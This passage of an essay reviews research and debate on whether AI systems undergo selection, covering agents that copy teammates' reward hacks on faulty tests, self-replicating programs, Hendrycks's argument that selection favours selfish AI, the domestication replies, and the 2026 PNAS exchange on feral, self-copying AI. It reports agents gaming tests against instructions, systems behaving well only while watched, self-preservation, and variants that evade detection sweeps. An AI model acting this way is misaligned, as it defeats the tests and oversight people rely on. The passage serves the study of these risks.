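Traits can also spread among models whose weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

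When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents that copied a teammate's cheat wrote their own version of it instead of pasting in the code.

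Acceptance seems to have worked partly as permission to cheat. Just telling single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. A note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Copying probably remained common because the cheat also showed the agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Unlike an animal that dies before it reproduces, a rejected solution can still be copied if it stays in the record.

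Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12 percent after three rounds.

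The cheating habit did not last well. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated more on a new problem, at a rate of 70 percent compared with 32 percent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Horizontal transmission was very effective within a task, but inheritance from one task to the next depended on how much of the earlier conversation an agent could still see.

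Models also differed in how readily they copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

### Programs that copy themselves

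In all of these cases, a person or a system that people built controls how models are copied. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, have removed more of this control. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) bred 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a "genome" of 100 ones and zeros that encoded its design. It learned to recognize handwritten digits and to copy genomes, then copied its own genome to produce offspring. Its accuracy on the digits determined how many offspring it could expect, and its copying errors were the mutations.

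Unlike an AI company's models, these networks inherited no learned weights, so every generation learned both tasks from scratch. Even so, the average number of errors per copy fell from between two and seven in the first generations to 0.04 in the last 500. Selection sometimes favoured networks that put slightly more effort into copying and became slightly worse at recognizing digits. One mutation had the opposite effect, raising digit-recognition accuracy from 93 to 96 percent but also increasing copying errors from less than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy. If errors occur independently, only about one copy in 250 would then be perfect.

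Shvartzman and Ram still rewarded digit recognition with offspring. The biologist Thomas Ray set no task in Tierra, a simulation he built around 1990, so a program's fitness depended only on how well it got itself copied. He placed a program of 80 instructions in a computer's memory. It did nothing but copy itself, and Ray made the copying slightly unreliable. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Shorter programs soon appeared because they took less time to copy. Some had only 45 instructions and no working copying routine, and reproduced by running the routine of a neighbouring program. Programs that resisted these parasites then spread.

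## Would selection set AI systems against people?

Nobody designed the parasites in Tierra, and AI systems in the wider economy could likewise come to have traits that nobody wanted, as Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more than others.
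2. Competition among companies and among armies will weaken people's control over which systems spread, so natural selection may come to dominate.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions that biologists know of are unlikely to cover how AI systems treat people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. They will displace people and disregard their interests.

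Behaviour is "selfish" here if it helps an organism or a system to spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish those systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand.

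Competition might favour such traits if, for example, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. If an agent earns $100 on an ordinary job, but on one job in twenty could earn $300 instead by breaking the law, the first company's agents average $100 a job and the second's $110, so the second company grows faster and others copy it. With a $1,000 fine, the law-abiding agents earn more once the authorities catch more than one violation in five, so competition favours the less scrupulous agents only where enforcement is weak.

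Self-preservation could spread in the same unplanned way. If one system is easy to switch off and a company depends on another for its daily work, the second is more likely to be running a year later. Hendrycks also expected people who rely on AI companions to resist losing them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested and kept it in service for another six months. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about, but on this argument, selection can favor a system that isn't trying to survive.

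### Why cooperation might leave people out

Animals often help one another, so selection does not always produce selfishness. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for this cooperation and argues that each would apply better among AI systems than between AI systems and people.

One is kinship. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × B > C

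where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI system and a person r is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough.

Reciprocity can favor cooperation between unrelated parties if each has something to offer the other. An AI system that gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a person, and gets 3 units from the person's help in return, gains by cooperating. It no longer gains if better machines reduce the value of the person's help to 0.5. Selection among groups would not protect people either if they contributed nothing, because a group made up only of AI systems would then do better than a mixed one.

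More intelligent AI systems might also be more moral. This would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and the systems acted on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be reckless to bet on all three. He thinks better training objectives, internal checks resembling a conscience, and regulation could all work against selection, though he expects each to have gaps.

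### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on cases like dogs, most of which are gentle with people even though they aren't related to their owners. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise establishes selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding by people, but his third premise is true only of blind selection.

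They argue that AI systems are domesticated, meaning that people control which variants reproduce. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. By the same test, the house cat is only partly domesticated, because most cats choose their own mates.

Control over reproduction can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose half the dogs in a population are aggressive, and in the wild aggressive dogs raise three pups for every two that gentle dogs raise. If pups take after their parents, the aggressive share rises from 50 to 60 percent in a generation. Now suppose a breeder lets all the gentle pups breed but only one in five of the aggressive ones. Of every 100 pups, 40 gentle and 12 aggressive ones become parents, so the aggressive share of parents is 23 percent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine whether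 a trait becomes more or less common.

Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill. Such systems would be fully domesticated, because the army would decide which ones to copy. Domestication does show that we should look for the source of danger in what the breeders want.

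### Whether competition forces the breeder's hand

A breeder under commercial pressure may not be free to choose. Hendrycks points to the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules its makers could inspect, to neural networks, which developers understand much less well. Developers gave up transparency because the opaque systems performed better. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety property that customers don't pay for, though it doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish.

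Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline with a poor safety record loses business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements and damage to its reputation contributed to its bankruptcy.

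But airline passengers share the risk of a crash, whereas someone who buys an AI system to write sales pitches doesn't suffer if the pitches mislead people. In most of El and Zou's experiments, models trained to win over an audience did become somewhat more misleading. Aviation shows that competition improves safety when the buyer bears the risk or a regulator requires it. Boudry and Friederich's other example, nuclear power, is closer to AI in this respect, because a reactor endangers its neighbours as well as its customers. Nuclear power also became very safe, but under very strict regulation.

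They also recognize that AI is harder to regulate than either. An engineer can list the main ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose system can cause harm in ways nobody has thought of. Its developers also don't fully understand how it works. To this last point, they reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders' ignorance did not make selection blind.

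Unlike a domesticated plant, an AI system might change its behaviour when people inspect it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests, and Hendrycks worries that an AI system could likewise behave well only while being tested. Boudry and Friederich call this argument close to circular, since a system has no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already has them. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, hidden selfishness would have to build up over many generations of models without developers noticing and selecting against it.

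That reply works better against worries about slow evolution from one model to the next than against worries about changes within a single training run. OpenAI's o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on, though no one had given it that aim. Seeking reward is far from wanting to survive or dominate, but the case shows that training can produce an unwanted motive, which the system then has reason to hide. Boudry and Friederich leave such catastrophes outside their argument, and admit that people would take little comfort from learning that natural selection was not to blame.

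Boudry and Friederich's largest concession concerns AI systems that escape human control and copy themselves, as feral animals do. They would expect these feral systems to develop animal-like drives and resist being switched off if the systems varied and competed for computing power over many generations. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. This is a fair point about Darwinism, but it shouldn't reassure people, because those systems would be planning for their own purposes.

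### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

Researchers discussed how close AI is to that condition in an exchange in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper there on evolvable AI, which they define as AI systems that can be copied with heritable variation and so undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. AlphaEvolve's search for programs is an example of the first, and Tierra is an example of the second.

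*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that breeding AI systems will stay safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape human control. A system could also harm people without being smarter than them, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

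Another reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 unsupervised copies of a program are running, and 1 percent of them are a variant that is harder to detect. A security sweep removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant, leaving about 99 ordinary copies and 50 of the variant. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions, the variant makes up a third of the population. After a second sweep, it makes up 96 percent of the survivors. A third sweep would remove only about half of all copies, compared with more than 98 percent in the first.

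Boudry replied in *PNAS* with a shortened version of his own essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that the self-improving programs his opponents find most worrying are still under human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their scores on coding tests that people chose. Boudry also points out that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program's skill is of no use outside chess. An agent that can write software and manage servers already has much of the skill it would need to keep itself running.

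The April paper objects that the domestication argument assumes centralized control over reproduction, when anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for traits that its developer rejected. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred medieval crops and most kinds of dog with no central plan. Selection by many breeders with different tastes is still not blind, and it may make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. This seems right as long as a person has to make every copy. A careless dog breeder's mistakes spread only as fast as other people choose to breed from those dogs, but if an AI system could copy itself without help, one person's mistake could spread without anyone else choosing to copy it.

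Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will one day go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also stresses that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But he points out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. A pest can do great and lasting damage without threatening anyone's extinction.

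Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle that people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. They also repeated that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 trials will reveal no such failure, yet ten million uses a day would produce about a hundred. They also noted that tests have shown that current AI systems can copy themselves without human help.

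This ability removes one of the barriers to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet evolution. Evolution would require copies to differ in ways that they pass on, and to keep multiplying outside anyone's control for many generations.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a further reply on his own site, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, since countries that rejected nuclear power burned more coal and had more deaths from air pollution. He also doubts that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings fool a predator leaves more offspring, but a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools its user. During training, however, answers that fool the grader change the model's weights, so training can reinforce a habit of deceiving even if it brings the model no benefit afterwards.

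The two sides still support similar measures. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The April paper, according to its abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they work against deception. It calls for complete central control over reproduction, but it is hard to see how anyone could achieve that for models whose weights are already public.

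It is also unclear when such controls should begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria and suggest assessing five properties of any AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next;
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or retraining;
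- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, and forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. These are mostly rules about what to allow, and their thresholds still need numbers. An obvious candidate from epidemiology is the average number of new copies that each unsupervised copy makes before somebody removes it. After ten rounds of copying, a hundred copies would become about 620 if that average were 1.2, or about 11 if it were 0.8.

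### Parts, procedures and the wish to please

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the comparison with animals misleads people even before the question of control comes up. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he observes that evolution tests whole organisms, which must stay alive to pass anything on. Developers instead select numerical weights, network designs, training methods and data according to how well the resulting system does its tasks, not how well it survives. A single AI product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, with no lasting individual that could benefit from a drive to survive.

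On Drexler's account, AI systems do not develop a drive to survive by default, but they can imitate one because they learn from text by people who have it. Training through extended interaction with the world could also produce something similar, and so could companies that build systems to maximize profit. Drexler treats these as risks of particular designs, which people could avoid.

He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but draws a less comforting lesson from it than Boudry and Friederich do. He most fears that AI systems will become extremely good at pleasing people. Social media recommendation systems have no aims of their own, but they have contributed to addiction and polarization by optimizing for measures their owners chose, such as time spent on the site. Much of this harm falls on the public, even though the systems do what their owners asked.

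Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some safe designs exist. This answers the claim that intelligence itself brings a drive to dominate, but not Hendrycks's argument, which concerns the systems that spread most widely. Customers could still choose a cheaper or less constrained system over a safe one. Hendrycks's argument would remain unanswered unless safe designs were competitive or governments prohibited the others.

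### People and AI as one unit

Selection could also act on people and AI systems together. In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that the two might one day form a single evolutionary individual. The precedent is the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe joined and eventually reproduced as one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in people's dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in the feedback loop in which people train AI systems that then shape what people do.

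A person and an AI device could evolve as a unit only if they reproduced as a unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes the simplest case, in which children inherit AI devices containing a copy of what their parents' devices had learned. Families with successful combinations of person and device would then leave more descendants with similar combinations. This would be very slow. A combination with a 10 percent advantage per generation would take 48 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to half, or about 1,400 years at 30 years a generation.

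Selection could act much faster on businesses. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that firms compete and vary but don't normally have offspring. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent much more closely than firms do now. With one round of copying a year, the same 10 percent advantage would take such firms from 1 percent to half in 48 years. Rainey expects that they would hire and keep people according to how well they followed the system's routines.

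Members of a larger unit usually lose some independence when they join. One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they made the AI. Hochberg is calmer, and notes that many such transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole may still be bad for a part that has its own interests. Evolving together would not make people and AI a single mind, either. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a single mind would require further kinds of organization. All of this is speculative, but the firm that copies itself needs no technology very far from what companies already use.

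### Obedient machines and their owners

Such a firm could displace many people even if all its machines were obedient. The dispute about domestication affects only the part of Hendrycks's conclusion about AI systems disregarding what everybody wants, since they would probably need aims of their own to do that. They could displace people just by doing what their owners want, as tractors replaced working horses without having any drives.

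According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock now account for more than 96 percent of the mass of mammals on Earth. Cattle crowded out wild animals because their owners wanted the land, not because cattle were fierce. Unlike wild animals, most people have a say in what happens to them, through votes and property, though gradual disempowerment could erode it.

Hendrycks counts unintended job losses as selfish behaviour, so he can fairly claim that this outcome fits his conclusion. But it calls for different remedies. When a company replaces its call-centre staff with an obedient system, the only control problem is that the staff have no control over the company. Taxes, benefits or a share in the ownership of the machines might help them, but better tests for hidden motives would not.

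Obedient AI systems can also weaken the people who direct them. Hendrycks describes a future in which AI systems help so readily that people forget how to manage without them, while the world becomes too complicated and fast for anyone to take back the decisions. No system in this scenario deceives anyone or resists being switched off. Making AI systems reliably obedient would remove much of the danger of a feral population, but it would probably also speed up the replacement of workers, because employers hand over more work to machines they can trust.
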